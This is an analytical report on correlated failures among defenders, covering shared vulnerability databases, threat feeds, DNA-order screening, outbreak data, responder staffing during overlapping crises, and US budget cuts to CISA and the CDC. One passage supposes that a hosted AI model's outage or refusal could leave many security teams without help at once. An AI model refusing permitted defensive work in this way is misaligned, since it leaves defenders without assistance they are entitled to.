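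Giving known defenders special access avoids much of this conflict. After the attack, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a program that lets trusted organizations use its models with fewer restrictions, The Record reports. Such access is most useful if arranged before an attack, but a small hospital or local newspaper is less likely to have applied than a technology company. Special access also leaves defenders dependent on the developer's servers and on government decisions. In June 2026, for instance, the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models.

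Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run on their own machines before they need it. This fallback is mainly meant to be available when the usual model is not, so it does not have to make different mistakes. A defender who also wants a second opinion on the evidence needs a model that fails on different cases, and GLM-5.2 might or might not be one. If most security teams keep the same open model in reserve, an attack that it misreads could mislead all of them when the hosted models are unavailable.

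## Which data and warning sources do separate defenders share?

Security teams can buy from different companies and run different AI models but still rely on the same data. Suppose a hospital runs three scanners that check its computers for software with known security flaws, and all three get their information from one public list. If the list omits a flaw, all three will miss it. If the list wrongly describes a safe program as flawed, all three will flag it, and staff may take the three warnings as independent confirmation even though they come from the same error.

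Suppose three scanners share a list of known flaws that omits 10% of real flaws, and each scanner independently overlooks 5% of the flaws on the list. One scanner misses 14.5% of real flaws, and the three together miss 10.0%. If their misses were fully independent, all three would miss only 0.3%. Two scanners using separate lists with independent omissions would both miss 2.1%, so adding a second list reduces misses more than adding a third scanner that uses the same list.

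The same applies to false alarms. Consider a program that is initially as likely to be flawed as safe, and sources that are each right 95% of the time. After three warnings, the chance that the program is safe is about 1 in 6,900 if the warnings are independent, but 1 in 20 if they were all copied from one list.

Real scanners disagree more than this example suggests. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven scanners on 48 containers, packages that bundle a program with the software it needs. The number of flaws reported ranged from 191 to 18,680 across the scanners. The two scanners that agreed most shared 69% of the flaws that either reported. Every other pair shared less than 40%, and two pairs shared none.

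The best predictor of agreement between two scanners was how many databases they shared (a correlation of 0.88). Scanners that agree therefore often use the same sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Churakova and colleagues recommend combining scanners that overlap little, but they did not check which of the reported flaws were real, so some of the extra findings could be false alarms. Despite their disagreements, the scanners also had one source in common, since about 98% of the flaws they reported carried a number from the same public list.

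### From the CVE list to a scanner

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of publicly known software flaws, each with a number that everyone can use to refer to it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the list since 1999, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker or another authorized organization assigns it a CVE number and publishes a short record. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copy the record into the National Vulnerability Database and may add a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. If attackers are already using the flaw, CISA adds it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which helps federal agencies and others decide what to repair first. Commercial scanners compare these records with the software on a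 customer's machines.

*A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) found that 70 of 82 studies on ranking flaws by urgency relied on standard databases such as these two. A team that replaced its scanner with a newer method from the research literature would probably still depend on the same databases.

The dependence became obvious on April 15, 2025, when MITRE warned members of the CVE board that its contract would expire the next day. *CVE Program Stays Online as CISA Backs Temporary MITRE Extension* (Hackread, 2025) quotes a letter in which a MITRE vice-president predicted damage to national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*, 2025). Some board members announced a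 nonprofit that could take over the catalog (Security Boulevard, *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’*, 2025). In June 2026, supporters of the program planned an amendment to the annual defense bill that would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026).

### Missing, late and wrong records

The contract scare did not interrupt the list, but the National Vulnerability Database has had a backlog since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any previous year, but 48,171 new ones arrived.

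On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's exploited-flaws catalog, flaws in software the federal government uses and flaws in software it classes as critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Other flaws stay in the database without the added details unless a user asks for them and NIST has time. NIST acknowledges that these criteria may miss some serious flaws. Flaws in specialized software used by a DNA company or a small newsroom could easily fall outside them.

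The number of CVEs has kept growing, partly because AI tools find flaws faster. By November 18, the 2026 total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At the 2025 pace, NIST would enrich about two-fifths of them. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize its National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

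Scanners can also miss a flaw that is on the list. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, as saying that a large and growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a scanner can't match the flaw to software on a customer's machines. Several scanners would then report no problem, and a customer could mistake their matching results for evidence that the software is safe.

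Other records are wrong. In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027. A wrong date usually does less harm than a missing product name, but any tool that uses the date to calculate how long customers have been exposed will also be wrong.

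### European and other alternatives

The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that this database is based on CVE numbers. Europeans can consult it if an American website is down, but it would lose a main input if the CVE program stopped. GCVE, which the Luxembourg response center CIRCL started in April 2025, is more independent because participating organizations can assign their own numbers without waiting for a central body.

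When organizations number flaws independently, one flaw may get several names, which can cause confusion. A 2024 flaw in Jinja, a popular tool for generating web pages, has one identifier in the US database, another at the software platform GitHub and a third at the security company Snyk. Churakova and colleagues found no direct mapping between Snyk's identifiers and CVE numbers. To avoid duplicate numbering, the institute wants a single global catalog funded by several governments, philanthropies and industry. Separate national services would build on it. This would protect the list from one government's budget decisions, but an error in the catalog would still reach everyone.

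Other organizations can also supply some of the missing details. GitHub's advisories and the OSV database, which cover mainly open-source software, provide their own lists of affected packages and versions, according to *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026). CISA announced in September 2025 that it would expand arrangements for others to enrich CVE records.

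### Threat-intelligence feeds

Threat-intelligence feeds describe attackers rather than the weaknesses covered by CVE records. The feeds list malicious web addresses, the fingerprints of harmful files and the methods of particular groups. Firewalls and malware detectors often load these lists automatically, so a false entry can spread without anyone checking it.

Security companies can copy one another's mistakes, as Kaspersky showed in an experiment it described in 2010. It labeled ten harmless files as malicious and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that shares such verdicts among security companies. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies had flagged the files. A user could therefore see 15 companies agree when 14 of them had only copied Kaspersky's false verdict.

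Combining feeds with different origins can add a lot of protection. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, looked for public signs of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Research from large security companies covered 42 of them. Adding US government alerts raised the total to 50, and a public collection of malware samples raised it to 52. The study's seven other types of source together covered 38 without the companies' research.

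These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers included only attacks that left a public sign beforehand or on the same day, and they also counted warnings published after an attack. They treated about a dozen companies as one source, so the results cannot show how often the companies repeat each other.

An earlier comparison found that two leading paid feeds overlapped by only 2.5–4.0% on the attackers they tracked. Emeksiz and colleagues cite this and conclude that paid feeds would add little coverage, but a more natural reading is that a customer of one feed misses nearly everything in the other.

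Defenders can also get warnings from social media. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects them from posts in several languages. Over 31 days, 1,126 of the system's warning signs also appeared in public feeds, and it found 18.7% of those first. It also identified eight exploited flaws before CISA added them to its catalog. Social media gave no head start on the other shared signs, so it works better as an addition to the feeds than as a replacement.

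### Screening DNA orders

Software that screens DNA orders compares each one with databases of known sequences, many of them public, and with government lists of restricted organisms. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist reviews the order and the customer. Competing screening tools can share the same reference data, so a dangerous organism missing from a list, or a mislabeled sequence in a database, could affect all of them.

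Tools can also share a blind spot in their method. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested several screening tools on variants of harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and thousands of variants passed undetected (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). According to a companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, some of the tools could not detect such variants reliably. After developers patched the software, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions had rated most likely to keep the original protein's function.

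The variants were hard for several tools, much as some radar inputs were hard for separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The 97% is an average across tools, not the rate for any one of them. If two tools each missed 3% of the variants, a company using both would miss 0.09% if the misses were independent and 3% if they were identical.

Cooperation also made the tools easier to fix. People from several companies and institutions worked together on the study, testing the tools on the same variants and distributing patches. A company working alone might not have found the problem, and would have had less reason to fix its competitors' software.

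Another safeguard is to check the buyer. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes James Diggans, a co-author of the *Science* study, on having equipment makers screen their customers as DNA companies do. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, encouraged this. Errors in a sequence database would not affect customer checks, but the checks have other weaknesses, such as false identities.

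*Perspective*, a paper on what biosecurity can learn from cybersecurity, argues that fixed lists are a poor defense against new designs and calls for shared threat intelligence. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that sharing it would help defenders detect more threats but would require safeguards against false entries.

### Outbreak data

Laboratories that track epidemics share reference data too. The main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their records daily. If one goes offline, scientists can use the other two. But the exchange also copies mistakes, so comparing the databases is a poor way to check a record's accuracy.

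Disease monitoring systems also share sources of early reports. ProMED, an email service founded in 1994, circulates reports from doctors, officials and local news. Other systems, including HealthMap and a platform run by the World Health Organization, have drawn on its posts, so an analyst may receive the same report through three systems. In 2023 ProMED's owner announced plans to charge for access, partly because others were copying and reselling its content. Many ProMED moderators, who also complained of late pay, stopped work in protest.

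Scientists have also argued over GISAID, the main platform for influenza and coronavirus sequences. Its users must identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied the data. These rules have encouraged countries to share sequences they might otherwise have withheld, but also give the platform power over who can do research. In March 2023 GISAID temporarily suspended access for scientists who had analyzed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to many early Covid-19 cases. It accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied.

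The suspension affected only a few people for a short time, but teams in many countries depend on the same permission to track new variants. Pathoplexus, a database that scientists launched in 2024, is an alternative for some viruses. It lets laboratories restrict the use of new data for a limited period before they become fully open.

### What platforms let researchers see

Fact-checkers and researchers often rely on the platforms they study for data on what is spreading there. On August 14, 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and election monitors had used it to find false stories, so its closure affected many organizations at once, less than three months before a US presidential election. Researchers and nonprofits had protested the decision (Ortutay, 2024). One researcher told Nieman Lab that so many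 had depended on CrowdTangle because Facebook had already closed their other authorized way of getting the data.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which it says provides high-quality data and meets its privacy and security standards. The library includes Facebook pages, groups and events, as well as public profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers, according to The Washington Times (2024). Applicants must belong to a university or a nonprofit that does research. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred researchers to the library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. A joint investigation that CJR published before CrowdTangle closed found that the library was less transparent and had fewer features than CrowdTangle.

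Fact-checkers in Meta's own program received access, while other groups had to apply for it or pay for a commercial service, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Grave step backwards’: Meta shuts monitoring tool in election year*. Some commercial services may get their data from the same platforms, so customers would need to ask where the data come from.

Researchers who have access to a platform's data can all receive the same faulty data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, mostly those whose political leanings were unclear. An Italian researcher had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Anyone using only that dataset could have checked their calculations carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion.

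In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. CrowdTangle inspired that rule, according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* (2024). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The law makes it harder for platforms to justify suddenly cutting off access, but researchers still depend on the platforms for the data.

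Volunteers can provide a more independent sample by installing software that records what they see on a platform. New York University researchers used this method to study political advertising until Facebook disabled their accounts in 2021, citing privacy. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, so the method works best as a check on the platform's figures.

### Adding a second route

Pooled data are often worth having despite these risks. Ten hospitals that each see two cases of an unusual pneumonia may each dismiss them, but a shared database would show twenty. If each hospital sent its cases to a different database to avoid a shared dependency, the outbreak could go unnoticed for longer. Defenders can keep the shared source and add a second one that draws on different data.

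| Shared source | Possible second route | What both may still share |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | GCVE, software makers' own notices | The person who first reported the flaw |
| National Vulnerability Database | Advisories from GitHub or OSV | CVE numbers and original records |
| Security companies' research | Government alerts, social media | Evidence from the same attack |
| DNA sequence databases | Checks on the customer | Customer records at the DNA company |
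| Meta Content Library | Samples from volunteers | Meta's decisions about what users see |

A second route is less valuable if it repeats some of the first one's mistakes. In the hospital example, two scanners reading independent lists would miss the same 2.1% of flaws. If half of the flaws missing from each list were also missing from the other, both scanners would miss about 6%. The EU's database is a useful backup, but despite its separate website, it may add less than a fully separate source would.

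A provenance check can show how much two routes overlap. Each alert would need to include its original source, the date of the original record and any changes others made. Analysts could then count independent origins instead of alerts. In Kaspersky's experiment, such a check would have traced all the companies' warnings to one claim.

Some vendors may refuse to disclose their sources because those sources are part of what they sell. Buyers can still look for copying by comparing which entries two feeds add, how soon an entry in one appears in the other, and whether both contain the same mistakes. A shared spelling mistake or wrong date is particularly useful evidence, since two teams working separately would rarely make the same one.

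## Can the same experts answer several crises at once?

Detectors and warning feeds help only if someone is free to act on them. A country may have enough trained people to handle either a serious cyberattack or a serious outbreak, but not both in the same two weeks. The response can then fall short even if all the equipment works and nobody makes a mistake. The coupling factor is the demand for the same people, so the shortage appears only when crises overlap. A compound crisis is two or more crises that compete for the same responders or make each other worse.

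Routine checks tend to miss a shortage of experts for simultaneous crises. Separate exercises for a cyberattack and an outbreak will each appear to have enough staff, because each can use the whole team.

Malware analysts and epidemiologists rarely do each other's work, so the overlap is mostly among the people who support both. Hospital technicians keep clinical computers running in an epidemic and rebuild them after a cyberattack, and the same press officers may have to answer questions about a disease and deny forged recordings. In December 2021, a ransomware attack stopped Maryland's health department from publishing COVID-19 case counts for about two weeks. The department had to restore its systems while managing a new wave of infections from the Omicron variant.

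### A team of 20

Suppose a government has 20 responders. Serious incidents start at random, four times a year on average, and each lasts two weeks and needs 12 people. The expected number of new incidents in any two weeks is 4 × 2/52, or 0.154, so the chance that at least one starts during a given incident is

1 − e^(−0.154) ≈ 14%

A team of 20 can handle one incident that needs 12 people, but two at once would need 24, leaving the team 4 short. At this rate of incidents, the team would run short about once every 21 months.

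Incidents can also cause one another, for example when criminals use an epidemic as a phishing lure. If one incident in five immediately sets off another, the chance of an overlap rises to 20% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 31%. The team would then have too few experts a little more than once a year.

Splitting the team into 10 people for cyberattacks and 10 for outbreaks would leave each half 2 people short in every incident. A shared team can still send 10 people to each incident when two overlap, so sharing is never worse if everyone can do both jobs. The danger comes when the plans for cyberattacks and outbreaks both rely on having all 20 people available.

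Two weeks is also optimistic, because recovery can keep people busy long after the emergency. Suppose each incident also occupies 4 people for the following six months. On average, two recoveries are under way at any time, which leaves 12 people, just enough for one new incident. About a third of the time, three or more recoveries are under way, and the team cannot fully staff even one new incident.

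### How much of FEMA's workforce was free?

Some of the best figures on overlapping demand come from natural disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the US government's response to them, and its incident management workforce runs response and recovery in the field. The table shows how much of that workforce was available to deploy, according to the *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

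| Date | Share of workforce available |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 hurricane season | 31% |
| Start of 2022 season | 34% |
| Start of 2023 season | 24% |
| Start of 2024 season | 17% |
| November 1, 2024 | 4% |
| Start of 2025 season | 12% |

The figure was low at the start of the 2024 season mainly because staff were already working on earlier disasters. FEMA had staff in the field for 73 disasters and emergencies in January 2024 and for 127 in November, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast less than two weeks apart. Staff cuts had also shrunk the agency by the start of the 2025 season.

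Some specialties had a much smaller share of their staff available than average. On November 1, 2024, only 9 of the 2,585 people who help survivors apply for aid were available, and only 13 of the 1,637 who handle supplies. FEMA sent out employees who were not fully trained, and they often had to pass applications to more experienced colleagues. By December, about 500,000 of these applications were waiting.

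Other agencies lent staff who already had regular duties. The Environmental Protection Agency has no employees who work only on natural disasters, so it sends some of its 210–260 oil and chemical spill coordinators, whose usual work falls behind. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it cleared hazardous materials from homes in 30 days, a job that would normally take two to four months. Many of its responders then reached their annual limit on overtime pay within months. Such a limit can make many responders less available at once, even if they work on different disasters.

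Older disasters can also take staff away from new ones. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that FEMA halved the extra staff for its call centers in early 2025, partly so that staff could work through claims from 2024. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas that July, survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls.

FEMA (2026) reported starting the 2026 season in a better position. On June 1 it had fewer than 3,700 incident staff deployed, compared with over 6,100 a year earlier, and over 5,700 people ready to deploy immediately. It gave no percentage to compare with the table, and since 2025 it has assigned disaster roles to almost all its employees, including many whose main job is something else.

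### What stopped during COVID-19

A long emergency can draw experts away from other threats, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Tuberculosis programs employ contact tracers and infection-control specialists, whom health departments urgently needed in 2020. Cronin, Railey and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the COVID-19 Response on Tuberculosis Prevention and Control Efforts*, collected assessments of 50 American programs that April. The response had affected contact tracing for infectious patients in 64% of them and the diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis in 52%. Eleven more programs could not be reached because their staff, or staff at the federal agency that monitors them, had moved to the pandemic response.

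Most of these effects were partial. Only 8% of programs reported a high impact on diagnosis and treatment, while 50% reported a high impact on education and training. Managers seem to have protected patient care first and cut work that would be missed only later. That is sensible in a short emergency, but in a long one it leaves fewer trained people for the next emergency.

For *The impact of the COVID-19 response*, Kintziger, Stone and colleagues (2021) surveyed 298 public-health workers, mostly in health departments, between August and October 2020. Of the 136 who had worked on infectious diseases before the pandemic, 69 had moved to other areas. More than half of those working on COVID-19 at the time of the survey had previously done disease surveillance. Respondents reported little capacity to investigate food poisoning outbreaks or carry out inspections. The sample was not representative,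 and people whose jobs had changed may have been more likely to reply.

The survey also found that average working time rose by 11.2 hours a week, which hid part of the departments' shortage. Every plan can rely on overtime without listing it, but two plans cannot use the same overtime, and people can work less of it as they tire.

Poorer countries moved the same kinds of staff. *Indirect health effects of the COVID-19 pandemic in Kenya* quotes a malaria worker who saw surveillance, malaria and laboratory officers transferred, some to manage quarantine centers. In *Providers’ experience on essential health services in primary healthcare units of Ethiopia*, a regional official recalls finding after about three months that other illnesses were killing more people than COVID-19. Health offices then received guidance to run COVID-19 services and other care side by side.

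### Teams of a few people

Some defenses depend on far fewer people than a health department does. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sends investigators from its Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year program that takes in only several dozen officers a year. A large outbreak could occupy most of them.

Software maintenance can depend on even fewer people. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a huge number of programs, and a small group of volunteers had to fix it while organizations around the world waited. Their first repair was incomplete, and they issued three more releases before the end of the month.

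Demand is also likely to rise for all such teams at once. The security team of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had seven members in 2025. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report of a flaw occupied three or four of them, and that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Many of the others came from people using AI. AI tools also find real flaws, so maintainers of unrelated programs may all receive urgent reports in the same month.

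### People who appear in several plans

Employers and emergency services often count the same person among their personnel. *Personelle Resilienz im Bevölkerungsschutz* (Meyer, Benesch et al., 2026) analyzes 12,804 survey responses from emergency volunteers in Bavaria. A third of the volunteers were active in a second emergency organization. About 38% had their main job in critical infrastructure, such as health care, energy or public administration, and 3% were military reservists.

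On paper, 100 volunteers fill 133 places if a third of them belong to two organizations. If employers also kept the 38 who work in critical infrastructure at their jobs, 62 people would be left to fill those places. This is close to a worst case, since not all 38 would have to stay at work around the clock. The second membership matters most for leaders, and half of the volunteers with two roles held a leadership position in the organization they would put first.

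The response rate was only about 3%, so the exact shares are uncertain. However, members of a committee of the German fire services had estimated a similar overlap of 20–30%, according to Deutscher Feuerwehrverband's *13. Tagung des FA Zivil- und Katastrophenschutz* (2025). Germany has no central record to check these estimates against.

Many German politicians want a register of volunteers. The lifesaving society DLRG opposes one in *„Doppelverplanung“ von Einsatzkräften & Helferregister* (2026), arguing that it would not add a single responder, would burden volunteers with paperwork and could show an enemy where the gaps are. DLRG also argues that people with two roles make the system more flexible, since a flood needs water rescuers and a house fire needs firefighters. This is a good argument when emergencies come one at a time, but if a flood and a large fire happen together, someone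 with both roles can respond to only one. Meyer and colleagues suggest that district authorities could keep regional registers, which would show planners how much the roles overlap without one national database.

The United States has similar problems. Most doctors and nurses in its National Disaster Medical System have other jobs, and Healthcare Dive reports that they may already be treating victims in their own hospitals when they are called up. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) criticized the government's target of 6,290 responders because it did not account for a nationwide event or several events at once. The U.S. Code requires rules on which commitment comes first when a responder has agreements with two bodies. These rules prevent arguments during a crisis, but one of the bodies will still lack a responder it had counted on.

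A reserve list can name far more people than will be available in a crisis. In June 2026, the Surge Capacity Force, FEMA's reserve of staff from other agencies, had over 7,600 people on its list. FEMA officials told GAO that they expected about 240 of them (roughly 3%) to be available for that year's hurricane season. About 1,290 had served after Helene and Milton.

Several response plans can also rely on the same contractor. Suppose a cybersecurity firm employs 100 responders and has promised five to each of 200 clients, ten times as many as it has. It can keep those promises unless more than 20 clients call at once, which is most likely when they all use the same faulty software. Clients would not find this problem by checking their own contracts.

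### Reserves, cross-training and mutual aid

A small reserve can make shortages much rarer if incidents are independent. Adding four people to the team of 20 lets it staff two incidents at once, so it runs short only when three overlap. This cuts the chance of a shortage during a given incident from 14% to about 1%. If one incident in five sets off another, the chance falls proportionally less, from 31% to about 6%. A reserve works best when its members, such as recently retired specialists, have no other emergency duty. Recruiting during a crisis is too late for some jobs. The Environmental Protection Agency's spill coordinators, for example, need years of training to reach even a basic level.

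Cross-training is cheaper, since it teaches existing staff a second job, but each extra helper may add less than one expert's work. Suppose four newcomers join eight experts, each newcomer does half an expert's work, and each takes up a quarter of an expert's time with questions. Together they add only one expert's worth of work. The same thing happened on a large scale when FEMA's less experienced staff passed applications upward. Training newcomers before the emergency would reduce the loss. Cross-trained people still have their old jobs, so planners have to decide which work will stop when they leave it.

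Mutual aid brings in responders from places that are not in trouble. Through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, American states can send each other staff and equipment. NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, counts 42 states with agreements that let local responders deploy under the compact in its *KeyInsights 2026 Biennial Report* (2026). Only 24 have a dedicated fund to speed up their pay. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects that states may need to take over more disaster work from federal agencies, which would make such agreements more important.

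Responders from elsewhere can often help in a regional disaster. A neighboring state with four independent two-week incidents a year would be free of them about 86% of the time, and after Hurricane Helene FEMA brought in staff from regions the storm had not hit. A contributor to the Heritage Foundation's *Who Will Help the Emergency Responders?* argues that help from other places works only when nobody needs it, because in a catastrophe every responder is needed at home. That goes too far for regional disasters, but the objection is much stronger for a pandemic or a flaw in widely used software, which can strike every neighbor at once. Agreements with distant partners, which help with a hurricane, may add little against those threats.

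AI could speed up analysis, as it did for Hugging Face's security team, and so reduce the number of people each incident needs. If it cut the need from 12 people to 8, the team of 20 could staff two incidents with four people to spare. Analysis and drafting are the easiest work to hand over to AI, but people still have to examine patients or, as after the CrowdStrike crash, restart computers by hand.

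The gain is less secure if the government then reduces the team to 16, just enough for two incidents with AI. Without the model, two incidents would again need 24 people, and the team would be 8 short, twice the original gap. Teams would also rely on a few model providers, so an outage or a refusal by the model would affect every team that uses the same provider, including teams in states that were supposed to lend each other staff. A government can keep a model in reserve on its own machines, as Hugging Face advises, and hold some exercises with the AI switched off to find out how many people the work needs.

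## Can one political or budget decision weaken many defenses?

Defenses that use different suppliers, AI models and staff may still get their money from one legislature and take orders from one president. In the United States, for example, the agencies that defend against cyberattacks, disease and foreign propaganda all lost people or programs in 2025 and 2026. Some of these losses had the same cause, and others only happened at about the same time.

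### Staff cuts at the cyber agency

CISA funds the CVE list of software flaws, protects civilian federal networks, and helps companies and local governments defend theirs. By June 2025 it had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff (Geller, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, 2025).

The Trump administration was shrinking the whole federal workforce, but it also had a specific grievance against CISA. The agency had talked to social media companies about false claims on elections and COVID-19, and Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that the White House still resented what it saw as CISA's role in suppressing conservative views.

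CISA describes the change as a return to its main job of protecting critical infrastructure. In *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*, CISA's acting director testified that its work was "squarely aligned with the agency's original statutory purpose" (Gottumukkala, 2026). The testimony cites three emergency directives in 2025 and 257 additions to the catalog of flaws that attackers are already using. Those figures show that CISA stayed active, but not what it would have done with 1,000 more people.

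Critics say the damage was severe. *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites CISA's assessment that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The administration also disbanded a review board that was investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. It suspended a council that had given companies legal protection when they discussed their weaknesses with the government, and the planned replacement had not appeared by April 2026. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $707 million from CISA.

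CISA has since begun to rebuild. About 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nobody has measured how much the cuts weakened protection. In August, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to find out, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

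### The funding lapse of February 2026

Funding for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, lapsed on February 14, 2026, because Congress could not agree on limits to immigration enforcement, a dispute unrelated to cyber defense. Three days earlier, Gottumukkala had told Congress that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees working without pay during a lapse. They would respond to imminent threats, share urgent warnings and staff the agency's operations center around the clock. CISA would stop planning, issuing new security guidance and developing new tools, and would pause work on a rule requiring companies to report cyber incidents.

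Ten weeks after the lapse began, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies testified that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. The earlier cuts had removed only about a third of the staff, so the claim seems to include the effect of the lapse. The 888 employees who kept working were 38% of the current workforce and about 27% of the workforce before the cuts. Headcount is a crude measure of capacity because CISA kept the people with the most urgent jobs. Like many tuberculosis programs during the pandemic, it gave up mostly preventive work, whose absence is harder to notice.

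Attackers disrupted Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, on March 11, about four weeks into the lapse. They reportedly used Microsoft's device-management tool Intune to erase computers and phones remotely, and a group linked to Iran claimed responsibility. The timing does not show that the lapse helped them, because CISA does not run private companies' networks and the United States was at war with Iran, which gave such a group a motive regardless of CISA's budget. There is no known evidence of a link, such as a warning that CISA would normally have sent but did not.

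A 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025 affected both CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks. The CDC stayed open during the February 2026 lapse because Congress had already funded the health department through September in a separate bill.

### Two ways of sharing warnings

Many agreements and laws expire on September 30, the last day of the federal budget year. On that day in 2025, CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings to state and local governments and helps them respond to attacks. The nonprofit that runs the center had served some 18,000 organizations, largely free of charge, and now relies on membership fees. CISA said the agreement had reached its planned end and that it would support local governments directly with grants, free tools and advisers, but the agency, which employs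 those advisers, had just lost a third of its staff.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired the same night. The law protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. Congress revived it in November 2025, but only until January 30, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse, which would have ended when Congress passed its next funding bill on February 3. The law now runs until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

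The cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties but keeps getting short extensions because Senator Rand Paul is blocking a long one, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long extension without an amendment that bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency with the same initials.

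The effect so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA and fewer details in the national database of software flaws, and attributed both to cuts to federal staff and funding. The two services belong to different departments and neither depends on the other, but budget cuts can weaken both.

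### Health and foreign influence

On April 1, 2025, the health department sent layoff notices to about 2,400 CDC employees as part of a plan to cut the department's workforce by about a quarter. It later called some of them back. During the fall shutdown, it sent about 1,300 more notices and withdrew roughly half almost immediately, saying it had sent some by mistake, including to staff of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which investigates outbreaks. The administration had sent such notices to thousands of workers across the government. It abandoned the policy behind them in a settlement with unions, according to Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*.

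Other biodefense decisions were made for separate reasons. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, arguing that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many scientists objected that the technology is the fastest way to make a vaccine against a new pathogen. That same month, the White House missed its own deadline for revising the federal rules on screening DNA orders.

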